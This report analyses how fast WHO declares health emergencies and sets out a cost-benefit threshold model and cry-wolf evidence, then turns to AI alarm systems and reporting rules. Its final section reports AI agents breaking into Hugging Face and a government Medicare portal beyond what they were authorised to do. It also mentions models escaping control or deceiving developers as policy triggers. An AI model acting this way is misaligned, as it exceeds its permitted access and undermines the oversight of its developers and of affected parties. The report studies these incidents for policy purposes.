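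Places inside the DRC make a better comparison, since they shared a government and the same lack of a vaccine. By November responders had controlled the outbreaks in Mongbwalu, Rwampara and Butembo, all early centres of the epidemic, and new cases in Bunia had halved. In July rapid response teams in Kisangani had kept five imported cases from spreading further. This suggests the measures worked in the DRC too where teams could reach people, though success may be easier in places that were less violent to begin with. The response delay therefore varied from town to town, and for the country as a whole it had not ended by late November.

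### Every declaration since 2009

In the table below, the alert date is the day WHO learned of the event, where that date is known. For West Africa, Zika and the 2022 mpox outbreak, it is the date of WHO's own first alert, so those delays may be slightly too short. Polio and the 2024 mpox emergency grew out of continuing outbreaks and have no obvious starting date.

| Emergency | Alert | Declaration | Decision delay | Reported cases at declaration | Later judgement |
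|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza A (H1N1) | 11 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 14 days | Nearly 1,000 in Mexico, mostly unconfirmed | Critics alleged a false alarm, mainly over phase 6 |
| Polio | No single date | 5 May 2014 | Unclear | No single outbreak to count | Little dispute |
| Ebola, West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 days | 1,711 | Too late, according to the main reviews |
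| Zika-linked disorders | December 2015 | 1 February 2016 | About 2 months | No total; 25 countries in the Americas had Zika | Research confirmed the suspected link to birth defects |
| Ebola, Kivu | 1 August 2018 | 17 July 2019 | 350 days | 2,512 | Lawyers faulted the earlier refusals |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 days | 7,711 in China, 83 elsewhere | At least eight days late, according to the Independent Panel |
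| Mpox, 2022 | 11 May 2022 | 23 July 2022 | 73 days | More than 16,000 | Disputed; nine of 15 advisers had opposed it |
| Mpox, 2024 | No single date | 14 August 2024 | Unclear | More than 15,600 in the DRC that year | Little dispute; the committee was unanimous |
| Ebola, Bundibugyo | 5 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 12 days | 10 confirmed, 246 suspected | Praised for speed; the epidemic still grew |

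Some of these figures depend heavily on the starting date. The Kivu count begins with a ministry reporting Ebola by name, whereas the 2026 count begins with an unknown illness. The 2026 delay was two days if measured from the laboratory result, which is why Liu says Tedros acted within 48 hours. Gizmodo's *Independent Health Review* gives five months for West Africa instead of four and a half, counting from the first notifications by Guinea and Liberia. By any of these counts, Tedros acted much faster in 2026 than WHO had in the two earlier Ebola emergencies.

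Shorter delays before a declaration have not consistently gone with better outcomes, and with so few emergencies over such different diseases, there is no reason to expect them to. The 2026 epidemic shows that a fast declaration is not enough to stop an epidemic from growing. It does not show that the declaration was useless, because we cannot know what would have happened if WHO had waited until July. Vaccine and treatment trials were running within about three months, and a later declaration might have delayed them and the opening of treatment centres while cases were doubling every three weeks. An even faster declaration could have saved very little time, since this one came only 12 days after WHO first heard of the illness, but a test in Ituri that could detect Bundibugyo might have saved weeks.

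## What early and late alarms cost: the theory and the evidence

WHO has declared nine emergencies since 2009, and they differ too much from one another to show how early a Director-General should act. A simple calculation can at least show what the answer depends on. It uses four quantities:

- ***p*** is the probability that the event is a true emergency.
- ***B*** is the benefit of a timely alarm in a true emergency, after subtracting the cost of the response.
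- ***C*** is the direct cost of a false alarm, such as cancelled flights and vaccine that nobody uses.
- ***K*** is the credibility cost of a false alarm, meaning the later harm that occurs because governments believe the next warning less.

An alarm is worth raising if its expected gain, *p* × *B*, exceeds its expected loss, (1 − *p*) × (*C* + *K*). Rearranging this gives the probability above which to declare:

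*p* > (*C* + *K*) / (*C* + *K* + *B*)

If *C* = 1, *K* = 2 and *B* = 50 (invented values, say in billions of dollars), the threshold is 3/53, or about 6%. With these numbers, a Director-General should declare an emergency even when the event is very probably not one.

Most alarms close to the threshold will therefore prove false. Suppose she declares emergencies over 100 outbreaks, each with a 6% chance of being a true emergency. About 94 will be false alarms, with total losses of 282, and the six true ones will bring benefits of 300, which leaves her slightly ahead. Her full record would look better, because she would also declare emergencies over outbreaks that were much more likely to be true emergencies. But a journalist who counted only the false alarms would still think she was incompetent.

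WHO's record is very different from this. Of its nine declarations, only the one over influenza in 2009 has led to a serious accusation of false alarm, and that accusation was mostly about phase 6. Either WHO has usually waited until little doubt remained, or the benefit of an alarm is much smaller than 50 times its direct cost, and both are probably true to some extent.

The threshold moves a lot when the consequences of an alarm change:

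| Invented case | *C* | *K* | *B* | Declare above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 1 | 2 | 50 | 6% |
| The alarm sets off border closures or automatic purchases | 10 | 2 | 50 | 19% |
| The consequences are mild and the wording states the uncertainty | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 | 2% |
| Governments barely react to a true alarm | 1 | 2 | 5 | 38% |

More flexible vaccine contracts in 2009 would have lowered *C*, and WHO could then have justified an earlier alarm. *K* depends on what governments think an alarm means. If WHO announces a one in ten chance of a severe pandemic and none follows, nobody can fairly say it was wrong, but WHO has no such defence if it simply announces an emergency.

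The last row of the table resembles February 2020, when most governments did little after the declaration. An alarm that nobody acts on has little benefit to offset the risk of a mistake. But *C* would also fall, because governments that ignore an alarm don't close their borders either, so this case is less bad than the table suggests. Travel bans are particularly harmful because they raise *C* when the alarm is false and, when it is true, lower *B* by keeping staff and supplies out of the affected country.

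### Waiting for better evidence

The threshold compares raising an alarm today with never raising one, but officials can also wait. If an outbreak doubles every *d* days, waiting *t* days multiplies its burden by 2^(*t*/*d*).

Suppose an uncontrolled epidemic would do 60 units of damage, and an immediate alarm would limit the damage to 10. The benefit of the alarm is 50, as before. If the outbreak doubles every week, an alarm seven days later limits the damage to 20, so its benefit is 40. The benefit falls to 20 after 14 days and to zero after about 18.

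Waiting can still be the right choice. Say a laboratory needs one week to find out for certain whether the emergency is real. By waiting for the result, the Director-General avoids the risk of a false alarm, which would mean a loss of 3. If the emergency is real, she loses 10 of the benefit. Waiting is better when (1 − *p*) × 3 is more than *p* × 10, or when *p* is below 3/13, about 23%. Being able to get a clear answer next week therefore raises the threshold for declaring today from 6% to about 23%.

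The result depends heavily on how fast the outbreak is growing:

| Doubling time | Damage after a one-week wait | Benefit lost by waiting | Declare today if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 days | 40 | 30 | 9% |
| 7 days | 20 | 10 | 23% |
| 21 days | 12.6 | 2.6 | 54% |

Ebola in West Africa was near the slow end of this range, and COVID-19 was nearer the fast end. Reported Ebola cases doubled about every two to three weeks after the declaration of August 2014. At that speed, waiting a week for decisive evidence would have been easy to defend. But Margaret Chan waited two months after receiving her staff's memo in June, and she was not waiting for any test result.

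Assuming that waiting will bring a perfect answer makes waiting look better than it is. Real investigations often leave most of the doubt in place, so officials lose time and still have to guess. On the other hand, outbreaks don't double forever, and people who see their neighbours fall ill start to protect themselves without any announcement. If growth slows by itself, waiting does less harm than the formula implies.

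Declaring an emergency doesn't stop anyone from gathering evidence. WHO could declare one on Monday, get the laboratory result the following Monday and end the emergency that day if the alarm proved false. The reason to wait is that some of the harm from a false alarm, such as lost trade and lost trust, is hard to undo. Waiting for certainty is less useful when an alarm does less harm. In the weekly example, if *C* and *K* together fell from 3 to 1, the threshold for declaring today would fall from 23% to 9%.

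### An agency that has to warn again

So far, *K* has been a fixed number, but in practice it depends on how governments interpret a warning, which depends on what they think of the agency. Alizamir, de Véricourt and Wang (2020), in *Warning Against Recurring Risks*, built a mathematical model of this problem with WHO in mind.

In their model, a public agency receives early information about a series of harmful events. Each time, it decides whether to warn a stakeholder, such as a government, which cannot see the information and must choose whether to take precautions. The agency's reputation is the stakeholder's belief about how accurate the agency's information is. The agency wants the stakeholder to respond properly to the current threat, but also to keep responding to later ones.

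The model is a dynamic Bayesian persuasion game. The agency chooses a rule for turning its information into messages, and the stakeholder, who knows the rule, interprets each message accordingly. For instance, if the rule is to warn about every event that looks at all dangerous, the stakeholder gives each warning less weight.

The best policy depends on the agency's reputation. The agency downplays threats when its reputation is low, sometimes exaggerates them when its reputation is high, and reveals everything it knows only when its reputation is moderate. Both distortions grow as its reputation approaches the moderate range, so it downplays threats most when its reputation is just below that range and exaggerates them most when its reputation is just above it.

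Exaggeration could protect an agency's reputation, plausibly by making its mistakes less revealing. If an agency is known to warn only when its data show real danger, a single false alarm suggests that its data are bad. A false alarm is less surprising, and damages its reputation less, if the agency is known to warn about some doubtful cases too. Similarly, when an agency that often downplays threats fails to warn of a disaster, people have less reason to conclude that it had no idea the disaster was coming.

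Alizamir and his co-authors applied their ideas to WHO in an interview that Medical Xpress published in March 2020. They said WHO has few resources of its own, and that credibility may be the only one it can use to make governments act. They also thought vague wording was hurting WHO, because the public may not have known how a "very high" coronavirus risk differed from a "high" one.

In the model's explanation of 2014, WHO downplayed Ebola because it had lost credibility over influenza. The record supports this only weakly, since the published staff messages do not mention the influenza dispute. A bigger problem is that nobody has measured WHO's reputation on the model's scale, so one can make the model fit either outcome afterwards, by assuming a high reputation if WHO exaggerated and a low one if it stayed silent. In the interview, the economists themselves attributed the January 2020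 delay partly to WHO's dependence on China for information and funding, a pressure separate from its reputation.

The model is more useful as a warning about incentives. A sensible agency that cares about future outbreaks may distort what it says about the current one, even if it is neither corrupt nor cowardly. Governments could reduce this temptation by judging WHO on whether its decisions were reasonable given the evidence at the time, but they usually judge it on how the outbreak turned out.

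Individual officials have a more personal reason for caution. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants, who were reluctant to warn about unlikely but large-scale risks. Participants expected that if nothing happened, others would think them alarmist and blame them for wasting society's resources. In the threshold rule, this expected blame makes *K* larger for the person giving the warning than for society. If *C* = 1, *B* = 50, and *K* is 2 for society but 20 for an official, she would wait until the probability reached about 30%. She would stay silent at probabilities between 6% and 30%, although society would gain from a warning. The participants were not WHO officials, who have professional duties and colleagues to share the blame, so the size of the effect among WHO officials is unknown.

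Under some conditions, a reliable alarm prevents the panic that people fear it will cause, as Basak and Zhou (2025) show in *Panics and Early Warnings*. In their model, many people separately decide whether and when to take an action that can contribute to a disaster, such as withdrawing money from a bank. The bank can fail because it is unsound, or because depositors panic even though it is sound. Basak and Zhou propose an alert that promptly warns of an impending disaster. People then do best by waiting for the alert and following it, so they have no reason to panic before it is issued.

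This works only if the alert is prompt and people know that it is. If WHO sometimes holds back for diplomatic reasons, as it did in 2014, people can't take its silence as reassurance. Also, in the model, people's own panic causes the disaster, whereas a virus spreads whether or not anyone panics. For outbreaks, the result therefore applies mainly to side effects such as panic buying and border closures.

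### Tornado warnings and the cry-wolf effect

Researchers call the loss of trust after false alarms the cry-wolf effect. Most of the good evidence comes from American tornado warnings, because there are thousands of them and about three-quarters are false alarms. The National Weather Service counts a warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in effect.

The strongest evidence for the effect comes from *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009), which compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. If false alarms had led people to ignore warnings, similar tornadoes should have hurt more people in areas with a higher false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that had been false.

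Where the false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher (a typical amount of variation between areas), expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher. The results were similar when the economists measured the ratio over different areas and periods. They also estimated that the national fall in false alarms over those years had reduced deaths by 4% to 11%.

The Weather Service could reduce false alarms by warning less readily, but it would then miss more tornadoes. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and warning times had effects of about the same size on casualties, and concluded that the service could not save lives by warning either more or less readily. This is roughly what the threshold rule would predict for an agency that had already found the right threshold. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more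 storms, giving shorter notice*, forecasters later adopted "a higher threshold for warning" anyway. Their skill had not changed, and they missed more storms and gave less notice.

The economists did not observe whether anyone ignored a warning. Areas with many false alarms may also differ from others in ways the economists could not control for, such as how well people can hear a siren or how far they are from a shelter.

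Surveys come closer to measuring actual behaviour, but their results conflict. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues contacted households within a month of severe weather and asked what they had done. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have taken protective action. But a county's actual ratio did not predict how many false alarms its residents thought there were. This makes the weaker response hard to explain, because residents did not seem to notice that their warnings were less reliable. They may learn from experience without being able to estimate how often alarms are false, or the counties may differ in some other way.

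Four years later, Lim, Liu and Egnoto, in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such link. Their four online surveys covered more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States. On average, participants thought about 39% of local tornado warnings were false, but the true figure in their counties was about 87%. Neither the actual share of false warnings nor the number of warnings in a county predicted whether people said they had taken protective action.

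Some of their answers contradict the fable. After a false alarm, 58% of participants said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 38% said they would second-guess them. Participants mostly reported relief and gratitude, and no more anger than during the warning. People who believed there were many false alarms were slightly more likely to say they had taken action. Taking action may have led to that belief, since people who often take shelter will remember more occasions when nothing happened.

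This is weaker evidence against the cry-wolf effect than it first appears. Participants reported their own past behaviour, and people may not respond to a false alarm the way they say they would. About 30% of participants lived in counties where every recent tornado warning had been false, and most of the others lived in counties with very high false-alarm ratios. With so little variation, the surveys could easily have missed a moderate effect.

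Trainor and colleagues also note that earlier research on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes mostly found no cry-wolf effect. False alarms probably weaken the response to tornado warnings somewhat, but much less than in the fable. Many people still take shelter, with about three false warnings for every true one.

### Salting the roads in a laboratory

Experiments avoid differences between counties because the researcher decides how many false alarms each person gets. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, asked students to manage a town's roads in winter. Each night they saw a temperature forecast and chose whether to spend $1,000 of the town's virtual money on salt. If they did not and the temperature fell below freezing, they lost $5,000.

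This is the threshold rule with *K* = 0. Wasted salt costs $1,000 and needed salt saves a net $4,000, so the best policy is to salt whenever the chance of freezing is above 20%. Most of the students got advice from a computer aid, and LeClerc varied the probability of freezing at which it recommended salt. He measured how much they trusted the advice, on a scale from 1 to 6, and how far they followed it compared with students who received none. A compliance score of 1.00 meant that the advice made no difference.

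| Aid recommends salt when the chance of freezing is at least | Recommendations | False alarms | Freezing nights missed | Final balance if followed | Trust | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | $14,000 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | $15,000 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | $10,000 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | $0 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

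Even with the most profitable advice, 64% of recommendations were wrong. Getting the false-alarm rate below 50% would have meant missing most of the freezing nights and losing the town a lot of money.

Trust rose as false alarms became rarer, the classic cry-wolf pattern, but students followed the advice most closely at the two middle settings. They trusted the aid with the fewest false alarms most, yet it had no effect on compliance, perhaps because it had missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights. Asking people whether they trust an agency is therefore a poor way to predict whether they will do what it recommends.

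Loss of trust doesn't fully explain the low compliance at the 10% setting. That aid often recommended salt when it wasn't worth the money, so a student who ignored it may have been making a good decision.

Half of the students who received advice also saw the probability of freezing. At the 20% setting, seeing it raised the compliance score from 1.11 to 1.20 and improved the quality of their decisions, while changing the setting from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to either. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), the published version of the experiment, draws the same conclusion. For an agency worried about its credibility, stating the uncertainty might be easier and more effective than raising fewer alarms.

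The 354 participants whose results LeClerc analysed played for a few dollars and made dozens of decisions with quick feedback. A health minister may see two or three PHEICs in a career, too few to learn WHO's false-alarm rate from experience. She is more likely to remember one notorious case, such as the unused vaccine of 2009. Weather research therefore gives a reasonable idea of how people respond to frequent warnings, but it may underestimate the damage from a single famous mistake.

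### Trust in WHO

Direct evidence on WHO's credibility after 2009 is limited. For *Longitudinal Investigation of Public Trust in Institutions* (2012), Bangerter, Krings and colleagues mailed a survey to 2,400 people in Switzerland in spring 2009 and again in spring 2010. The 602 people who answered both times reported moderate to high trust in WHO and in medical organisations. Trust does not appear to have collapsed, although Switzerland is only one rich country, and people who answer two long surveys about institutions may trust them more than most people do.

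Public trust is also only part of the question, because a PHEIC is addressed mainly to governments. The politicians who condemned WHO in 2010 had their own reasons to blame it for money they had spent. No study seems to have measured whether ministers took WHO less seriously after 2009, so the claim that the influenza episode weakened later alarms is plausible but largely untested.

Late alarms may reduce trust too. *The effect of COVID-19 on public confidence in the World Health Organization* used survey data from 40 countries and treated the arrival of the disease as a natural experiment. Trust in WHO declined at the onset of the outbreak, more among men than among women. Many people at the time accused WHO of reacting too slowly, but the study can't separate any effect of a slow response from the effect of a frightening new disease, which might reduce trust in a health agency even if it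 had acted perfectly.

Research on tornadoes supports the same conclusion. Lim and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Ripberger and others in which both missed tornadoes and false alarms lowered trust in the Weather Service. The threshold rule leaves out the trust lost when an agency misses an emergency. If *M* is the harm to the agency's credibility from a missed emergency, the threshold becomes (*C* + *K*) / (*C* + *K* + *B* + *M*), which is always lower. With the starting numbers and *M* = 10, it falls only from 6% to 5%. The drop can be large when the direct benefit of an alarm is small. With *B* = 5 and *M* = 5, for example, the threshold falls from 38% to 23%. An agency that stays silent to protect its reputation may be overlooking the credibility it would lose by missing an emergency.

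### What declarations have changed

The value of *B* should depend on how much money and help a PHEIC brings, but nobody seems to have published an estimate that separates the effect of the declaration from that of the worsening outbreak. For example, the large American commitment to the Ebola response in 2014 came only after cases had multiplied, which would have alarmed the US government even without a declaration.

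*Follow the money* counted more than US$165 billion in international funding for preparedness and building health capacity between January 2016 and December 2022, a period with several PHEICs. Funding was fairly steady, and the shares going to most areas of work changed little. The exception was immunisation, which grew from 15% of the total in 2021 to 40% in 2022 because of COVID-19 vaccination. Declarations therefore did not visibly change most long-term funding, but these figures do not measure the emergency money that a declaration is meant to attract.

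The evidence on travel and trade is better, though it also lacks a proper comparison. During the COVID-19 pandemic, most governments went beyond WHO's advice, as more than 40 had during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. *The need for a coordinated international pandemic response* (Eaton and Humphreys, 2020) describes a meeting in Oman on 3 February 2020, four days after the declaration. Seif Al-Abri, a senior health official, told the national aviation security committee that WHO did not recommend travel restrictions. Half an hour after he left, he heard that the government was suspending flights to and from China.

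Some governments would have imposed these restrictions without an emergency declaration, so only the extra restrictions that a declaration causes should count against it. Nobody has a good estimate of how many there are. The record does show that governments often impose restrictions despite WHO's advice against them.

Restrictions can also delay reporting of the next outbreak. *Concealing Disease* analysed how quickly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014 and found evidence that slow reporting reflects unwillingness as well as weak surveillance. *C* therefore includes the harm from future outbreaks that WHO hears about too late because a government feared for its trade. The affected country also bears most of the cost of an alarm, while much of the benefit goes to its neighbours, so its threshold for raising one will be higher than the world's even if its officials are honest and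 agree with WHO about the probability.

### Where the time goes

Hoffman and Silverberg (2018), in *Delays in Global Disease Outbreak Responses*, compared the sources of delay in the 2009 influenza, West African Ebola and Zika emergencies. They found that slow global mobilisation caused more delay than poor surveillance. In this report's terms, the decision and response delays together were longer than the detection delay. A York University press release, *York U research explains why global responses to pandemics are too slow* (2018), blames "political dilly-dallying" and adds that outbreaks during holidays and in summer may be deadly.

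Three outbreaks are too few to test explanations, and Hoffman and Silverberg present theirs as hypotheses for further research. The 2026 Ebola epidemic does not fit the pattern well, because its detection delay was much longer than its decision delay, though the response then took months.

Brazil provides many more decisions to compare. In 2024 it had its largest dengue epidemic on record, and each state and city government could decide whether to declare a public health emergency. Declaring one gave a government quicker and more flexible access to money and supplies. *Early Warning Systems and Emergency Declarations During Brazil's Largest Dengue Outbreak* (Barberia, Boing and colleagues, 2026) compares the dates of these declarations with the level of risk in all 27 states (counting the Federal District as one) and their capitals.

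They used a four-level scale, from normal to epidemic, with numerical thresholds. For example, a state reached the alert level if its weekly rate of cases stayed above the 75th percentile of past years for four weeks in a row, or if more than 0.05% of probable cases died. It reached the epidemic level if cases then grew exponentially while still above the 75th percentile, or if the death rate rose for five weeks in a row. The PHEIC has no comparable numerical thresholds.

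All 27 states reached the alert level, and 24 went on to the epidemic level. Only 11 of those 24 declared an emergency, all after the week in which they reached the epidemic level and 3 to 19 weeks after they reached the alert level. Seven capitals declared an emergency themselves and state declarations covered another five, 4 to 25 weeks after the alert. Some badly affected places, including the state of Bahia and the city of Belém, never declared one.

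Each extra consecutive week at the alert level was associated with 23% higher odds that a state would declare an emergency. Barberia and colleagues take this as a sign that governments responded to long exposure rather than to early warning. But the count covers the whole season, including weeks after a declaration, so the association partly reflects that states with longer epidemics were more likely to declare at some point. Political alignment with the federal government made no significant difference, although a real effect could easily have gone undetected with only 27 states.

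The scale comes from a plan that Brazil's health ministry published in 2025, and the researchers applied it to the events of 2024. This weakens the comparison with a working alarm. Governors had other surveillance data at the time, but they couldn't have ignored this alarm because it didn't exist yet. The study also doesn't estimate how many cases or deaths the delays caused.

Still, many governments waited to declare an emergency, even though they had a financial reason to declare and Brazil's dengue surveillance was good enough to show months of unusually high transmission. The law required them to present evidence that the outbreak could endanger public health and overwhelm local services, which is much easier once clinics are full. Some may also have expected the state or federal government to step in, or feared that a declaration would look like an admission of failure in an election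 year.

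## Alarms for AI, 2023 to 2026: what exists and how it performed

No organization has the authority to declare an international AI emergency. The UN Security Council comes closest, because it could call an AI incident a threat to international peace, as it did with Ebola in September 2014. But any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, could veto that decision. The UN's scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025, only writes assessments.

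Several narrower alarms exist. AI companies announce when a model crosses a danger level they set themselves. European and some American rules require these companies to report serious incidents to a regulator. China has added AI to its national emergency planning, and in September 2026 it and the United States agreed to warn each other of AI incidents.

### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

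Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, ranks models by the harm they could help to cause in a few fields, including cybersecurity. Under the April 2025 text, a model reaches the top level, Critical, if it could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's leaders decide on the advice of an internal safety group, much as WHO's Director-General decides on the advice of the Emergency Committee, but OpenAI, unlike WHO, sells what it is judging.

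OpenAI first used the Critical level in 2026, for its flagship model GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (Reuters, 2026) reports that on 7 August the company said it could not rule out that the unreleased model was Critical in cybersecurity, and paused internal work on it that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the designation on 1 September, 25 days later. OpenAI began releasing the model on 3 September but limited its full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

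OpenAI handled the uncertainty fairly well. It tightened its controls because it could not rule out a danger, without waiting for proof. But the alarm did not require anyone outside OpenAI, including governments, to act, and OpenAI alone decided that the safeguards were good enough for a release two days after the designation.

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, credits the companies with clear internal triggers but criticises them for treating each hazard separately. For example, their policies have no explicit trigger for a cyberattack that disables a biology laboratory's safety systems, or for a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but then fails to improve itself.

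Mengesha also says the policies firmly commit companies to holding back a model that lacks the required safeguards. This is no longer true of Anthropic, which in February 2026 dropped its pledge to pause development in such a case, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A company can change its own threshold whenever meeting it becomes burdensome, whereas WHO's member states needed more than two years to amend theirs.

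In late September OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). A capability threshold could easily miss this problem, because it concerns how the model behaves.

### Reports to a regulator

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU's voluntary 2025 code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, specifies the number of days. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

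| Rule | Event | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
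| New York | Safety incident | 72 hours |

The reporting period starts when the developer learns of the incident or of its model's part in it, so a company that is slow to notice has not yet missed the deadline. The same is true of a health ministry's 24 hours under the International Health Regulations (IHR).

California's definition is also narrow. Most of the events it covers involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone might not count.

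It is too early to say how well these rules work. California keeps the reports confidential and will publish its first anonymised summary in 2027. The European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. None of these rules obliges the regulator to warn governments outside its own jurisdiction, so the Australian government, for example, might never learn of an incident reported to California.

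China's general plan for national emergencies, revised in February 2025, covers AI safety along with other hazards. Separate rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, set four grades of severity with numerical thresholds, such as the number of people whose data have leaked. If an incident reaches the second-lowest grade, operators of critical infrastructure must report it within one hour and most other network operators within four. These deadlines are far shorter than the European or American ones, but they apply to the organisation whose network suffers the incident, and the rules have no special provisions for AI. The Chinese authorities have apparently not announced an AI emergency under either the plan or the rules.

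### A line between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials first held high-level talks on the dangers of AI in 2023, in Woodside, California. The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping seemed serious about an emergency line. But at the follow-up talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that Beijing tends to see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Later in 2024, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

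The Trump administration showed little interest in the talks until spring 2026, when the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to break into computer systems alarmed the US and Chinese governments. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that by 21 September the two sides had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Trump and Xi approved a channel during Xi's state visit to Washington that week.

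*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com, compares the two governments' announcements of the channel, which used almost the same words. The White House promised a channel for "SI incidents", using Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". China's State Council wrote "AI incidents". *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, uses "AI-related incidents".

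The choice between "SI" and "AI" probably matters less than how serious an incident has to be to justify a call. The early proposal concerned threats to national security, but the announcements cover "incidents" of any size. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke in November of "serious incidents", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, describes a line reserved for major emergencies. These descriptions could support quite different thresholds for an official deciding whether to call Beijing.

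Eight weeks after the agreement, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* compared the channel with Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow. He warned that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

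Experts who spoke to VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested different triggers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to internet resources in the US or China. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His Brookings colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, and said both leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command.

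Triolo also pointed out that each government would first need a domestic system that makes its own companies report. A government can't warn another about something its own companies haven't told it. Both countries have a serious gap here, since American reporting duties come from a few states and China's cybersecurity rules mainly apply to the victims of an incident.

China's commerce ministry said the channel's first AI dialogue took place within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who lead those consultations, chaired the dialogue. This gives the channel access to powerful people who already meet often. It also puts AI warnings on the same agenda as tariffs and chip sales, and a similar mixture helped derail the 2024 talks.

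Since then, the two governments have mostly been scheduling talks. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the next talks to cover how to test advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI. He mentioned no progress on the incident channel in the remarks reported by AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). UDN gives 27 November as the date of the second dialogue. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in a Chinese business magazine, was still discussing what the agenda should include. Neither government seems to have published an account of the outcome.

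Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that September's modest results might be close to the most the relationship allows, VOA reports. He still thought talking could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence.

### Two incidents by their dates

In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for Medicare statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that individual records had been exposed, according to EconoTimes. In July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during what was meant to be a contained exercise.

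| | Hugging Face | Australian Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 11 to 13 July | June, exact day unclear |
| First to find out | Hugging Face, by 16 July | Apparently OpenAI |
| OpenAI linked its own system to the event | 20 July | By 10 September |
| Government notified | Unclear | 10 September |
| Made public | 16 July, by Hugging Face | On or after 10 September |

The July dates come from *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026) and press coverage of it. Hugging Face told the public about the attack within five days of its start. Four days after that disclosure, OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, and then moved to contain them. OpenAI and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published full reports on 26 August, 46 days after the attack began.

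This was quick by the standards of disease outbreaks. Guinea's Ebola epidemic spread for about three months before WHO announced it. But Hugging Face is a technology company that could spot an intruder, and a less capable victim might have taken much longer.

Reporting was much slower in the Medicare case. The access was reported to the Australian government 72 to 101 days later, depending on the exact day in June. Bundibugyo virus seems to have circulated in Ituri for about as long before WHO heard of the illness in 2026, but OpenAI was supervising its own model.

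The comparison is imperfect because nobody in Ituri knew about the virus during those weeks, while OpenAI may have known about the access for some of the time. The company might have found it while checking old records after the July attack, in which case most of the delay was in detection, or it might have known since June and told nobody until September. The published dates fit both explanations. A regulator would need the date of discovery to determine which is correct and to apply the European and Californian deadlines.

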